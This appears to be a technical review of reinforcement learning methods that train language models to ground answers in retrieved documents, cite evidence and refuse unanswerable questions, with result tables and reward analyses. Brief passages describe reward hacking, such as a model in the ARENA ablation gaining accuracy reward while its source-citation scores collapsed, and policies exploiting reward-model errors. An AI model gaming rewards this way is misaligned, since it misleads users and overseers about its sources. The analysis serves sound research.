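Ground-GRPO raised Trust-Score by 11.5 points for the reasoning versions of three models and 7.0 for the instruction-tuned versions, averaged over the models and the ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 datasets. The reasoning versions gained 8.0 points in answer correctness, 15.2 in grounded refusal and 11.3 in grounded citation. The instruction-tuned versions gained 16.4 points in citation. Trust-Score is the mean of the three parts, so the instruction-tuned versions' gains in correctness and refusal must have averaged only about two points.

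Most of the instruction-tuned models never learned to refuse. The table shows the share of questions each model answered after Ground-GRPO, and it includes a fourth model, Google's Gemma-2-9b.

| Model | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4b | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen-3-8b | 70.8% | 52.5% | 34.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share that is answerable | 64.3% | 29.5% | 20.7% |

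LLaMA-3.1-8B answered only 1% to 4% of these questions before training and refused none of them afterward. Qwen-3-8b did learn to refuse, with grounded refusal scores of 64 to 68, well above the 45 to 49 expected from a coin toss.

### Did the models run out of refusals?

GRPO can reinforce refusal only in groups that contain both refusals and answers, and the difficulty is getting the model to refuse even once in a group. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for rewards with two values, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of successes in a group of G replies. In a group of eight, one refusal gives 0.33 and four give the maximum of 0.5, so a single refusal still produces an update two thirds of the maximum size.

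A shortage of refusals before training does not explain why some models failed to learn to refuse. Answer ratios and refusal scores on ExpertQA imply that, before training, Qwen-3-4b refused 2.2% of the unanswerable questions, Qwen-3-8b 1.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B 11%. Of the three, only Qwen-3-8b learned to refuse, although it started with the lowest rate.

The shortage may have arisen during Stage 1, which rewards only answers. The reasoning version of LLaMA refused about 2% of the unanswerable ExpertQA questions after Stage 1, and 65% after Stage 2. Stage 2 presents 1,500 unanswerable questions four times each, which makes 6,000 groups. About 900 of those groups would contain a refusal if the model refused 2% of the time, but only about five would at a rate of 0.01%. If Stage 1 lowered the instruction-tuned models' refusal rate that far, Stage 2 had almost no refusals to reinforce. This is an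 inference, because Sim and colleagues do not report how often these models refused after Stage 1.

The QAMPARI results support this. Qwen-3-4b and LLaMA-3.1-8B answered almost every question, with correctness scores of 0.46 and 0.93 out of 100. Half of the training questions were answerable, so a model that always refuses earns an average of 0.5 points beyond those for format, while one that always answers wrongly earns 0.25. Yet the models kept answering. When no reply in a group is a refusal or a correct answer, all the well-formatted replies earn the same reward, so GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from, whether or not the question is answerable.

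Gemma-2-9b needs a different explanation, since it got most of the answerable QAMPARI questions right. If a model cannot tell which questions are answerable, it earns more reward by answering all of them once more than half of its answers to the answerable ones are both right and well cited. Gemma may have reached that point, and if so, the reward favored answering everything.

An instruction-tuned model can still learn to refuse. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and three other models on mathematics problems. When every training problem was solvable, the LLaMA model refused none of the unsolvable word problems in one test set. When the researchers made a tenth of the training problems unsolvable, by removing or changing information, it refused 79% of those test problems. The instruction-tuned models often learned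 to refuse within 50 steps, while a Qwen model without instruction tuning took 100 to 150.

That experiment had no answer-only first stage, and every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. It also used PPO, whose critic can still penalize a reply when all the replies to a question fail. Any of these differences could explain why the LLaMA model learned to refuse in that experiment but not under Ground-GRPO.

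### Does reasoning help a model refuse?

Before any training, the reasoning versions scored higher on Trust-Score in eight of Sim and colleagues' nine comparisons, mainly because they refused more accurately. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite when they tested two reasoning models on unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were made from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also attributes weaker abstention to training for reasoning.

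LLaMA's results on ExpertQA also fit the pattern in AbstentionBench, although the tasks differ because many AbstentionBench questions come without documents to search. Before Ground-GRPO, LLaMA's reasoning version refused 3% of the unanswerable questions and its instruction-tuned version refused 11%. But the Qwen models refused 21% to 22% with reasoning on and about 2% with it off. Reasoning helped where switching it on made an existing model examine the documents, which is weaker evidence for reasoning models in general.

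Reasoning models are not always better starting points for reinforcement learning either. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models to use a search engine, one general-purpose and one a reasoning model distilled from R1. With GRPO, the general-purpose model answered 42.0% of test questions correctly and the reasoning model 10.0%. With PPO, the figures were 43.4% and 34.4%. The reasoning model rarely called the search engine early in training, so it had few successful searches to learn from. In both studies, whether a model already produces the rewarded behaviour seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

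### Adding example answers

SFT can supply the missing behaviour. The table gives Trust-Scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen-3-4b, with training methods in the order Sim and colleagues applied them.

| Training | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-GRPO | 55.53 | 14.90 | 25.55 |
| SFT | 61.33 | 52.60 | 36.54 |
| SFT, Ground-GRPO | 64.01 | 42.79 | 44.62 |
| Ground-GRPO, SFT | 57.22 | 39.54 | 28.41 |
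| SFT, DPO | 64.88 | 50.83 | 40.09 |
| SFT, DPO, Ground-GRPO | 64.21 | 50.55 | 47.94 |
| Ground-GRPO, SFT, DPO | 58.45 | 38.44 | 29.83 |

SFT beat Ground-GRPO on every dataset, by as much as 38 points on QAMPARI. The three models that answered nearly every question after Ground-GRPO alone still refused some when SFT came first. This is the best evidence that they had produced too few refusals to reinforce, although SFT also taught them which questions to refuse. The review *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise calls SFT essential when a model cannot produce enough successful answers by itself.

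Qwen-3-8b, which had learned to refuse without examples, is the exception. On ELI5, Ground-GRPO alone gave it a Trust-Score of 54.74, better than any combination with SFT or DPO. But on QAMPARI, it scored 43.95 with Ground-GRPO and 60.82 with SFT.

Other comparisons of training on examples with training on rewards also gave mixed results. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to follow documents over memory, and found small gains from GRPO, moderate gains from SFT and the largest gains from DPO. In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025), GRPO did better than supervised training. On a difficult set of tax questions unlike the training data, supervised training cut one Qwen model's citation score by 54%, while GRPO's results were mixed but still better.

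### Why paragraphs improved and lists got worse

Across the four models, adding Ground-GRPO after SFT raised Trust-Score by 4.4 points on ELI5 and lowered it by 9.7 on QAMPARI. Adding it after SFT and DPO raised the score by 4.2 points on ELI5 and lowered it by 7.2 on QAMPARI. The next table averages all eight comparisons and breaks the score into its parts.

| Dataset | Answer correctness | Grounded refusal | Grounded citation | Trust-Score |
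|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | −8.3 | −1.5 | +5.1 | −1.6 |
| QAMPARI | −10.7 | −7.0 | −7.7 | −8.5 |
| ELI5 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +9.8 | +4.3 |

About three quarters of the improvement on ELI5 came from citations. The improvement was largest where the distilled model had cited badly. The two Qwen models started with citation scores between 35 and 42 and gained 15 to 21 points. LLaMA-3.1-8B had already reached 69.73 after SFT and DPO, and Ground-GRPO lowered that to 54.52. Sim and colleagues suggest that long answers leave more for reinforcement learning to improve, because the model has to combine and support several claims. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) likewise found that GRPO added little to well-designed SFT when the output was highly structured.

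They give two reasons for the losses on short answers. String matching can reject right answers, and a strict reward makes the model cautious, so it lists one or two items even when the documents contain more.

The QAMPARI answers got worse by the string-matching measure. Average correctness on the answerable questions that a model answered, calculated from the published scores, fell when Ground-GRPO followed SFT. It went from 75% to 53% for Qwen-3-4b, from 87% to 72% for Qwen-3-8b, from 88% to 59% for LLaMA and from 77% to 70% for Gemma. Some of the fall could come from the models answering harder questions that they had previously refused. But Qwen-3-4b earned less total credit for correct answers than before, despite answering 55 more answerable questions.

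Either reason could explain those numbers, but both have a weakness. Exact match was also the training reward, so training should have favored wording that passes the test. The caution explanation is weak because the program probably adds up the rewards for all statements, in which case an extra item can't lower the total. Training would favor shorter lists only if the program averages the rewards or scores each reply once. Counting the items in each answer would have tested that explanation.

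Neither reason explains why refusal got worse. Ground-GRPO raised the answer ratio on QAMPARI in all eight comparisons. After SFT, Qwen-3-4b answered 189 of the 295 answerable questions and 138 of the 705 unanswerable ones. After Ground-GRPO, it answered 244 and 326, so most of the extra answers were to questions it should have refused. These answers probably lowered the citation score too, since an item missing from the documents has no passage to cite.

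The balance of answerable and unanswerable training questions may be responsible. Before Ground-GRPO, the distilled models answered an average of 63% of ASQA questions and 32% of QAMPARI questions, close to the shares that are answerable. Afterwards they answered 51% and 48%. Half of the Stage 2 training questions are answerable, and Ground-GRPO seems to have trained the models to answer about that proportion, which made them refuse too often on ASQA and too rarely on QAMPARI. The pattern does not hold for ELI5, where they answered only 28%. Sim and colleagues could have tested this explanation by changing the share of answerable questions in Stage 2.

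### Why Ground-GRPO should not come first

Running Ground-GRPO before SFT gave a lower score than SFT alone for every model on every dataset, by an average of 17 points. Running it before SFT and DPO also lowered every score, by an average of 16 points compared with SFT and DPO alone. LLaMA answered every QAMPARI question after Ground-GRPO but only about 4% of them after the SFT that followed, compared with 34% after SFT alone, so the losses don't come from the model continuing to answer too much.

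Sim and colleagues suggest that a model trained first with Ground-GRPO may lack the grounding or fluency to benefit from SFT. That can't be the whole explanation, because untrained models benefited more from the same SFT.

The same thing happens in mathematics. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its average accuracy on five sets of problems. Accuracy was 47.3% after SFT, 49.4% after reinforcement learning, 52.5% after SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and only 37.4% after the reverse order. They observed that reinforcement learning made the model's outputs nearly deterministic, and that the model then learned little from SFT. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, offer another explanation, that SFT changes a model's parameters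 much more than reinforcement learning does and overwrites what the model had learned. Overwriting would explain why the gains from reinforcement learning disappear, but not why the model ends up worse than with SFT alone. Nearly deterministic outputs that hinder later learning would explain both, though nobody has measured this effect in Ground-GRPO.

Doing SFT before reinforcement learning does not always help. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which SFT made later reinforcement learning less effective. But it also cites a recent comparison that corrected bugs in earlier training software and found that simple SFT followed by reinforcement learning performed best.

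### Results on unfamiliar questions

On ExpertQA, the instruction-tuned models had these Trust-Scores:

| Training | Qwen-3-4b | Qwen-3-8b | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.14 | 39.05 | 39.55 |
| Ground-GRPO | 35.17 | 60.92 | 30.23 |
| SFT | 42.43 | 53.43 | 52.91 |
| SFT, Ground-GRPO | 49.02 | 55.81 | 51.06 |
| SFT, DPO | 45.39 | 53.29 | 49.86 |
| SFT, DPO, Ground-GRPO | 55.97 | 57.40 | 51.28 |

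Ground-GRPO improved distilled models in five of six cases, all except LLaMA after SFT. Applied alone, it made Qwen-3-4b and LLaMA worse than with no training, but it gave Qwen-3-8b its best result. That model refused 84% of the unanswerable questions, answered 57% of the answerable ones, and scored eight points higher than the same model trained in reasoning mode. Reasoning models gained more on average, but an instruction-tuned model had the highest score on ExpertQA.

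Ground-GRPO after SFT and DPO raised Qwen-3-4b's score by almost 11 points, but this gain is less useful than it looks. About 80% of it came from better citations, which are scored only in the answers a model gives, and the share of answerable questions the model answered fell from 46% to 39%.

Distillation can also make models refuse questions they should answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both trained on Trust-Align. Both abstained on almost 90% of unanswerable questions, up from 36% and 57%, but attempted only about 43% of the answerable ones. Every other configuration attempted at least 79%. However, the benchmark accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align trains models not to give, so it counts some intended refusals as failures.

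### How fair is the comparison?

Distillation used about 27,000 examples, while Ground-GRPO used about 3,000 questions. The difference in training is smaller than it looks, because Ground-GRPO sampled about 100,000 replies over the four passes. But a score for a reply carries less information than an answer written by GPT-4. The experiment cannot separate the value of GPT-4's help from that of the extra questions. SFT on the same 3,000 questions would have been a fairer test.

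Sim and colleagues also tried distillation only on instruction-tuned models, because the Trust-Align answers contain no reasoning. Their comparison of Ground-GRPO with SFT therefore used the kind of model that benefits less from Ground-GRPO. Reinforcement learning came close to distillation when it started from a reasoning model. On ExpertQA, each reasoning version trained with Ground-GRPO scored within three points of its instruction-tuned counterpart trained with SFT and DPO, though it used far fewer questions and no answers from GPT-4. Sim and colleagues did not test whether a reasoning model would do better still after SFT on examples that include reasoning, such as those in OCC-RAG.

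## GRACE: one reward for judging evidence, quoting it and answering

In *GRACE* (January 2026), Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge whether the documents contain enough evidence, quote the supporting text and answer. They used every reward from the first update, and their models learned to recognize missing evidence. Sim and colleagues' models, by contrast, learned refusal poorly when every reward applied from the start.

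The model reasons first. If it judges the evidence sufficient, it then copies the supporting sentences into an evidence block. Otherwise, it opens a block that flags the evidence as insufficient and writes there what it recalls about the question. It gives a short answer after either block. Flagging is milder than the refusals in Trust-Align and Ground-GRPO because the model may still answer from memory, as long as it warns the reader. In one published example, the Qwen model flagged the evidence as insufficient and then recalled the right answer. In another, the LLaMA model flagged the evidence and answered "unknown".

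### Making answerable and unanswerable versions

Zhao and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and, separately, on 2,593 from QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. Both datasets identify the passages and sentences that support each answer, but they contain few questions without evidence, so the researchers created more.

The easy way would be to give half of the questions only their supporting passages and the other half only random distractors. A model could then do well by refusing whenever the passages are off topic, the shortcut that OCC-RAG's data also avoids. Zhao and colleagues used a harder construction:

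1. Five retrieval methods each fetch five passages for every question. One matches keywords, one compares meanings, and one compares meanings and then reranks the results. The other two return the supporting passages themselves and random passages.
2. For each method separately, a program splits the questions at random into two equal halves.
3. In the sufficient half, if a supporting passage is missing, it replaces the lowest-ranked passage.
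4. In the insufficient half, the program swaps every supporting passage for a distractor.
5. The program merges the five sets and deletes duplicates.

The number of passages stays at five, so it doesn't reveal whether the evidence is present. About 15 in 16 questions also appear in both halves, once with their evidence and once without it, because the chance that five independent splits all put a question on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16.

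*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of distractors matters in supervised training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and tested it on four datasets, with three training runs per version. The version trained only on answerable questions answered every unanswerable test question. Adding refusals paired with passages from other questions lowered that rate only to 66.58%. Using distractors that matched the question lowered it to 0%, with the same accuracy on answerable questions (66.13%) as training without refusals.

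### The gated reward

The reward depends on how far a reply gets:

- 0 if the format is wrong
- 0.5 if the format is right but the model opens the wrong block
- 1.5 if it correctly flags the evidence as insufficient
- 1.5 + Rc if it correctly opens the evidence block

Rc is the content reward, which scores the quote and the answer:

Rc = α × ROUGE-L(quote, reference evidence) + β × ROUGE-L(answer, reference answer)

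ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the share of the output that this series covers, recall is the share of the reference that it covers, and the score is their F1. Suppose the reference evidence is "The tower opened to the public on 15 May 1889", and the model also copies "during the World's Fair in Paris". The texts share ten words, so recall is 1, precision is 10/16 and the score is 0.77, whereas an exact-match test would give 0.

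Partial credit works less well for short answers. If the reference is "15 May 1889", then "May 15, 1889" scores 0.67 because only two words are in the same order. The wrong date "15 May 1888" also scores 0.67.

The next table applies the reward to the Eiffel Tower question. Document A gives the opening date, B describes the foundations and C describes the painting.

| Documents | Block | Reply | Total |
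|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Evidence | Quotes A exactly, answers 15 May 1889 | 1.5 + α + β |
| A, B and C | Evidence | Quotes A exactly, answers January 1887 | 1.5 + α |
| A, B and C | Insufficient | Answers 15 May 1889 | 0.5 |
| B and C | Insufficient | Any answer | 1.5 |
| B and C | Evidence | Quotes B, answers 15 May 1889 | 0.5 |

The program does not score answers after a flag, so the model gains nothing by remembering more.

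A gate makes one reward depend on another. The model gets a reward for its choice of block only if the format is right, and for its quote or answer only if it has chosen the right block. This orders the skills within each reply, while every reward remains active throughout training. Ground-GRPO instead orders them over the course of training, and it teaches answering before refusal, whereas GRACE rewards an answer only if the model has judged the evidence correctly.

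### When opening the evidence block pays

Let s again be the chance that the documents suffice. Leaving aside the format points, opening the evidence block earns s(1 + Rc) on average and flagging earns 1 − s. The evidence block therefore pays when

s > 1 / (2 + Rc)

Zhao and colleagues do not give this break-even probability, but it follows from their reward. It is at most 50%, for a model that earns no content reward, and falls to 40% at Rc = 0.5 and 33% at Rc = 1. A model that is better at quoting and answering therefore has more reason to answer on doubtful evidence. Ground-GRPO's threshold, by contrast, rises to 67% for a model that cites badly.

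As in Ground-GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can return the threshold to one half. In GRACE, this can happen if all the replies that use the evidence block earn the same Rc.

### The training algorithm

GRACE uses a modified version of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed for long mathematical reasoning. *DAPO* (2025) removes the KL penalty, gives every word equal weight so that long replies count for more, and penalizes replies that approach the length limit. It also lets an update multiply a word's probability by up to 1.28 instead of 1.2. The old limit mainly held back unlikely words, because a word with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012, while a word at 0.9 could rise all the way to 1.

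DAPO also discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. Adding this step, called dynamic sampling, to the other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

Zhao and colleagues left out dynamic sampling, arguing that a continuous reward already makes the replies in a group differ. This holds only for replies that correctly open the evidence block. On an unanswerable question, the only possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1.5. If a model correctly flags such a question 90% of the time, all eight replies earn 1.5 in 43% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

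This waste grows late in training, once the model is usually right. A shortage of refusals at the start would do more harm, but GRACE probably did not have one. Before training, given a prompt with one example refusal, Qwen3-4B flagged 42% of the unanswerable questions on QASPER and 61% on HotpotQA. LLaMA flagged 31% and 89%, respectively. The training prompt contained no examples, but it told the model to choose between the two blocks. Sim and colleagues' LLaMA reasoning model almost never refused before training, which may explain why a combined objective hardly taught it to refuse.

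### Results against prompting and supervised training

At test time, the models received the top three retrieved passages. A question counted as answerable if the retriever had found its supporting passages. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, decided whether replies to answerable questions were correct and whether replies to the others flagged the missing evidence. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the percentages of replies that passed in each group, so a model that flagged missing evidence for every question would score 50.

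| Model and training | QASPER: correct | QASPER: flagged | QASPER: balanced | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: flagged | HotpotQA: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompting | 78.83 | 42.23 | 60.53 | 89.53 | 60.78 | 75.16 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 62.25 | 67.33 | 64.79 | 84.12 | 44.12 | 64.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.25 | 74.90 | 74.58 | 91.55 | 66.18 | 78.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, prompting | 70.58 | 30.68 | 50.63 | 27.36 | 89.22 | 58.29 |
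| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SFT | 62.75 | 62.95 | 62.85 | 87.50 | 50.49 | 69.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.08 | 74.50 | 72.29 | 88.85 | 44.61 | 66.73 |

GRACE gave Qwen3-4B the highest balanced accuracy on both datasets. On QASPER, the model flagged 82 more of the 251 unanswerable questions than it did with prompting, but got 55 fewer of the 1,200 answerable ones right. On HotpotQA, it improved on both kinds of question, but by only 17 questions out of 500. Zhao and colleagues emphasize a much larger HotpotQA gain in exact match, from 17.57% to 65.20%. Most of that gain came from matching the wording of the reference answers, since the judge had already accepted 89.53% of the untrained model's answers.

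The SFT models trained on the same questions and passages, but their target replies contained only the right block and the answer, without any reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models memorized the template without learning how to judge the evidence. GRACE's models reason before they answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. SFT on reasoning traces, as in OCC-RAG, would be a fairer comparison.

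Missing reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues trained their model to refuse without reasoning. Their test was easier in one respect, since its unanswerable questions came with no supporting passages. HotpotQA questions need two passages, and GRACE's test seems to count a question as unanswerable if either is missing. In GRACE's training data, unanswerable questions had all their supporting passages removed, so the models were never trained on questions with only part of the evidence. This might be why GRACE missed a third or more of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions.

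For LLaMA on HotpotQA, SFT beat GRACE by 2.3 points with the original retriever and by 1.7 and 2.3 points with two others. On QASPER, GRACE beat SFT by 6 to 9 points with the same three retrievers. The mixed result for LLaMA therefore depends more on the dataset than on the retriever.

The training helped little on a dataset the model had not trained on. A GRACE model trained on QASPER scored 75.10 on HotpotQA, almost the same as Qwen3-4B with prompting alone. It scored half a point more than the prompted model with keyword retrieval and 2.7 points less with reranking. It still gave short answers that matched the reference wording. The training did not reduce general knowledge. Qwen3-4B's score on a selection of subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was 66.0% before training, 66.1% after training on HotpotQA and 67.6% after training on QASPER.

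### Changing the data and the reward

Zhao and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, changing one part of the method each time. The last column gives the ROUGE-L score of the quoted evidence.

| Version | Correct | Flagged | Balanced | Quote overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRACE | 91.55 | 66.18 | 78.87 | 70.36 |
| Equal weights for quote and answer | 89.19 | 56.37 | 72.78 | 60.79 |
| Exact match instead of ROUGE-L | 92.57 | 62.75 | 77.66 | 21.82 |
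| Supporting passages or random distractors only | 91.22 | 59.80 | 75.51 | 45.43 |
| One retrieval method | 89.53 | 62.25 | 75.89 | 59.67 |
| No forced adding or removing of passages | 92.23 | 67.16 | 79.70 | 62.56 |

Rewarding only exact matches made the quotes much worse, probably because a model rarely copies the annotated text exactly and so almost never earned the reward. The answers, which are short enough to match exactly, improved slightly. Partial credit therefore seems useful for quotes but unnecessary for answers.

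Equal weights lowered balanced accuracy more, to below the score for prompting alone, possibly because a right quote with a wrong answer then earns the same reward as a wrong quote with a right answer. Liu and colleagues describe this loss of information. But the largest drop was in flagging, which the weights do not affect directly. If the change also increased the total content reward, it would have lowered the break-even probability and encouraged answering. Zhao and colleagues do not report the values of α and β, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

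The simple construction, with random distractors, lowered flagging by six points and quote overlap by 25 points. A model trained only on supporting passages never had to find the evidence among other text. Forcing passages in or out did not help when the test used a retriever from the training data, but it raised balanced accuracy from 76.16 to 79.02 when the retriever was unfamiliar.

None of these versions removes the gates or introduces the rewards in stages. The results show that a combined objective can teach a model to flag missing evidence, but not whether the gates were responsible.

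### Models that refuse too much or too little

Zhao and colleagues also tested Trust-Align and ARENA, which uses reinforcement learning with rewards for answers and citations. For each method, they tested released models and a version of Qwen3-4B they trained themselves.

| Model | QASPER: correct | QASPER: flagged | QASPER: balanced | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: flagged | HotpotQA: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
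| Trust-Align 3B | 41.17 | 80.88 | 61.03 | 44.59 | 67.16 | 55.88 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 33.67 | 88.45 | 61.06 | 24.32 | 86.76 | 55.54 |
| Trust-Align 8B | 9.67 | 97.61 | 53.64 | 22.64 | 88.73 | 55.69 |
| Trust-Align, Qwen3-4B | 36.83 | 60.96 | 48.90 | 11.49 | 96.57 | 54.03 |
| ARENA 7B | 69.67 | 7.97 | 38.82 | 88.18 | 9.31 | 48.75 |
| ARENA 8B | 69.17 | 0.40 | 34.79 | 87.84 | 0.00 | 43.92 |
| ARENA, Qwen3-4B | 73.50 | 20.72 | 47.11 | 90.54 | 38.73 | 64.64 |

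(The paper prints 38.41 for the balanced accuracy of Trust-Align 7B on QASPER, apparently because it averages the wrong columns. The correct mean is 61.06.)

The Trust-Align models were good at flagging missing evidence but got few answerable questions right. Poor retrieval was not the main cause, because the 8B model answered only 18% of the QASPER questions and 34% of the HotpotQA questions correctly even when the researchers supplied exactly the passages each question needed. These figures do not separate refusals from wrong answers, but a model that flags 98% of unanswerable questions and gets 10% of answerable ones right is probably refusing nearly everything. Some of the failures may also come from the unfamiliar task, since the Trust-Align models had trained on different datasets with longer answers.

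ARENA has the opposite problem, and its reward explains why. *Towards Transparent RAG* describes the method under the name TRACE. The model lists the passages it will use, writes an analysis and gives a short answer. It can earn:

- Format: 1 point if all the sections are present and in order.
- Accuracy: 1 point for an exact match with the reference answer.
- Relevance: 1 point for listing exactly the needed passages, or 0.5 for any other list that includes at least one of them.
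- Bonus: 10 points if the other three scores are all perfect.

The bonus changes the advantage GRPO assigns to partly right replies. Suppose one of seven replies is perfect, three have the right answer but an incomplete list of passages, and three earn only the format point. Without the bonus, the rewards are 3, 2.5 and 1, and the partly right replies have an advantage of +0.70. With the bonus, the perfect reply earns 13 and the advantage of the partly right replies falls to −0.21, so training discourages them even though their answers are right.

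When the researchers removed the bonus, exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 58.4% to 60.4% between steps 25 and 95, but the relevance score fell from 86.2 to 13.6. The model had learned to earn the accuracy reward without naming its sources properly. With the full reward, accuracy was 62.8% and the relevance score was 91.3.

ARENA's reward doesn't cover missing evidence, and every training question came with the passages it needed. As in RAG-RL, guessing therefore earned more reward than refusing. Training Qwen3-4B this way cut the share of unanswerable questions it flagged from 42% to 21% on QASPER and from 61% to 39% on HotpotQA.

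### How fair is the test?

The comparison also includes three agents, among them Search-R1, that learned to issue their own search queries. Zhao and colleagues allowed each agent only one turn and counted a request to search as flagging insufficient evidence. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent notices that something is missing, but it prevents the agent from finding the missing passage and counts an extra search as a failure when the first passages were enough. Zhao and colleagues report that GRACE beat the best agent by more than 15 points in overall accuracy on both datasets, but the published scores show a lead of 15.7 points on QASPER and 13.4 on HotpotQA.

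GRACE also had the advantage of training on questions from the dataset it was tested on. The released Trust-Align models had trained on neither dataset, and ARENA only on HotpotQA. This advantage was partly offset because every baseline received three worked examples in its prompt, including one refusal, while GRACE received none.

The labels are another source of error. A question counts as unanswerable when its reference passages are missing, even if another retrieved passage contains the answer. A model loses credit if it finds the answer there and quotes it properly.

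Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of limited computing resources. The test includes 204 unanswerable HotpotQA questions, so a flagging rate near 66% has a standard error of about 3.3 points from the choice of questions alone. GRACE's 5.4-point lead over prompting on those questions could easily be due to chance, but its 33-point lead on QASPER is far too large to be explained that way.

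## Changing the weight of rewards during training

GRACE kept its rewards fixed throughout training, while Ground-GRPO switched on its refusal reward between two stages. A trainer can also change the weight of a reward gradually. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, more than doubled their reward for correctness over the first 800 updates. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Xu, Wu and colleagues rewarded their search agent only for right answers during one pass through the data, then phased in small rewards for faithful reasoning.

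### RSRR: a growing reward for correctness

Rajapakse and de Rijke call their method reward shaping for refusal and reasoning (RSRR). They used PPO to train LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, on BeerQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia passages. They added examples that mix the relevant documents with distractors, and made an unanswerable version of each question by replacing every relevant document with a distractor. The model writes its reasoning, then gives either an answer or a fixed code that means no answer is available.

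The reward for a complete reply is

R = R(relevance) + 0.8 × R(quality) + R(correct) + R(format)

- R(relevance) = Rel(question, reasoning) − the highest Rel(question, document) among the supplied documents, where Rel is a relevance score.
- R(quality) is a rating of the reply's fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
- R(correct) = +φ if the answer matches the reference and −φ if it doesn't. On an unanswerable question, the reference is the refusal code.
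- R(format) = +1 if the reply has the required tags and −1 if it doesn't.

The value of φ is 3 for the first 100 updates. It then rises linearly to 7 at update 800 and stays there for the remaining 1,290 or so. At update 450, for example, a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 5. An unfinished reply loses another 2 points, and the usual KL penalty applies.

Only the correctness and format rewards are fixed checks. The relevance score comes from RankLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to rank search results, and the quality score comes from Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to rate replies. Both are larger than the model being trained, which can learn to exploit their mistakes.

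### What the relevance reward encourages

The relevance reward is the ranking model's score for the reasoning minus its score for the best single document, so it is positive only if the reasoning scores higher than every document. Rajapakse and de Rijke intend this to make the trained model combine evidence from several documents and ignore distractors. But the best document's score is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so subtracting it can't change which reply earns more. PPO's critic can also learn to predict that constant from the prompt. In effect, the reward only measures how relevant the reasoning is to the question, according to the ranking model.

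The relevance reward also doesn't measure whether the documents support the reasoning, because the ranking model compares the reasoning only with the question. In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose the only documents provided are the ones about the foundations and the painting. The sentence "The tower opened to the public on 15 May 1889" is more relevant to the question than either document, so it would probably earn a positive relevance reward even though neither document supports it. Only the correctness reward penalizes the answer that follows.

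The balance between these two rewards affects when the model should refuse. Let s again be the chance that the documents suffice, and q the chance of a right answer if they do. With the correctness reward alone, answering earns φ(2sq − 1) on average and refusing earns φ(1 − 2s). Answering therefore pays when s > 1/(1 + q), whatever the value of φ. Now suppose that the reasoning before an answer earns δ more points for relevance and quality than the reasoning before a refusal. The break-even probability becomes

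(1 − δ/2φ) / (1 + q)

For a model that always reads correctly, with δ = 2, this is 33% when φ is 3 and 43% when φ is 7. The schedule would then make the model more cautious as training proceeds, which matches Rajapakse and de Rijke's aim of exploration early and refusal later. They do not report how large the relevance rewards were, so the real shift could be much smaller or larger.

### Refusal accuracy and wrongful refusals

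Rajapakse and de Rijke compared RSRR with the untrained model and with a PPO run that left out the relevance reward. They used four test sets: BeerQA, the biomedical sets BioASQ and PubMedQA, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require unstated reasoning steps. The table gives averages across these sets. When the evidence is missing, the only correct reply is the refusal code. A wrongful refusal is a refusal when the evidence is present.

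| Measure | Untrained model | PPO without relevance reward | RSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, evidence removed | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy, evidence only | 43.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
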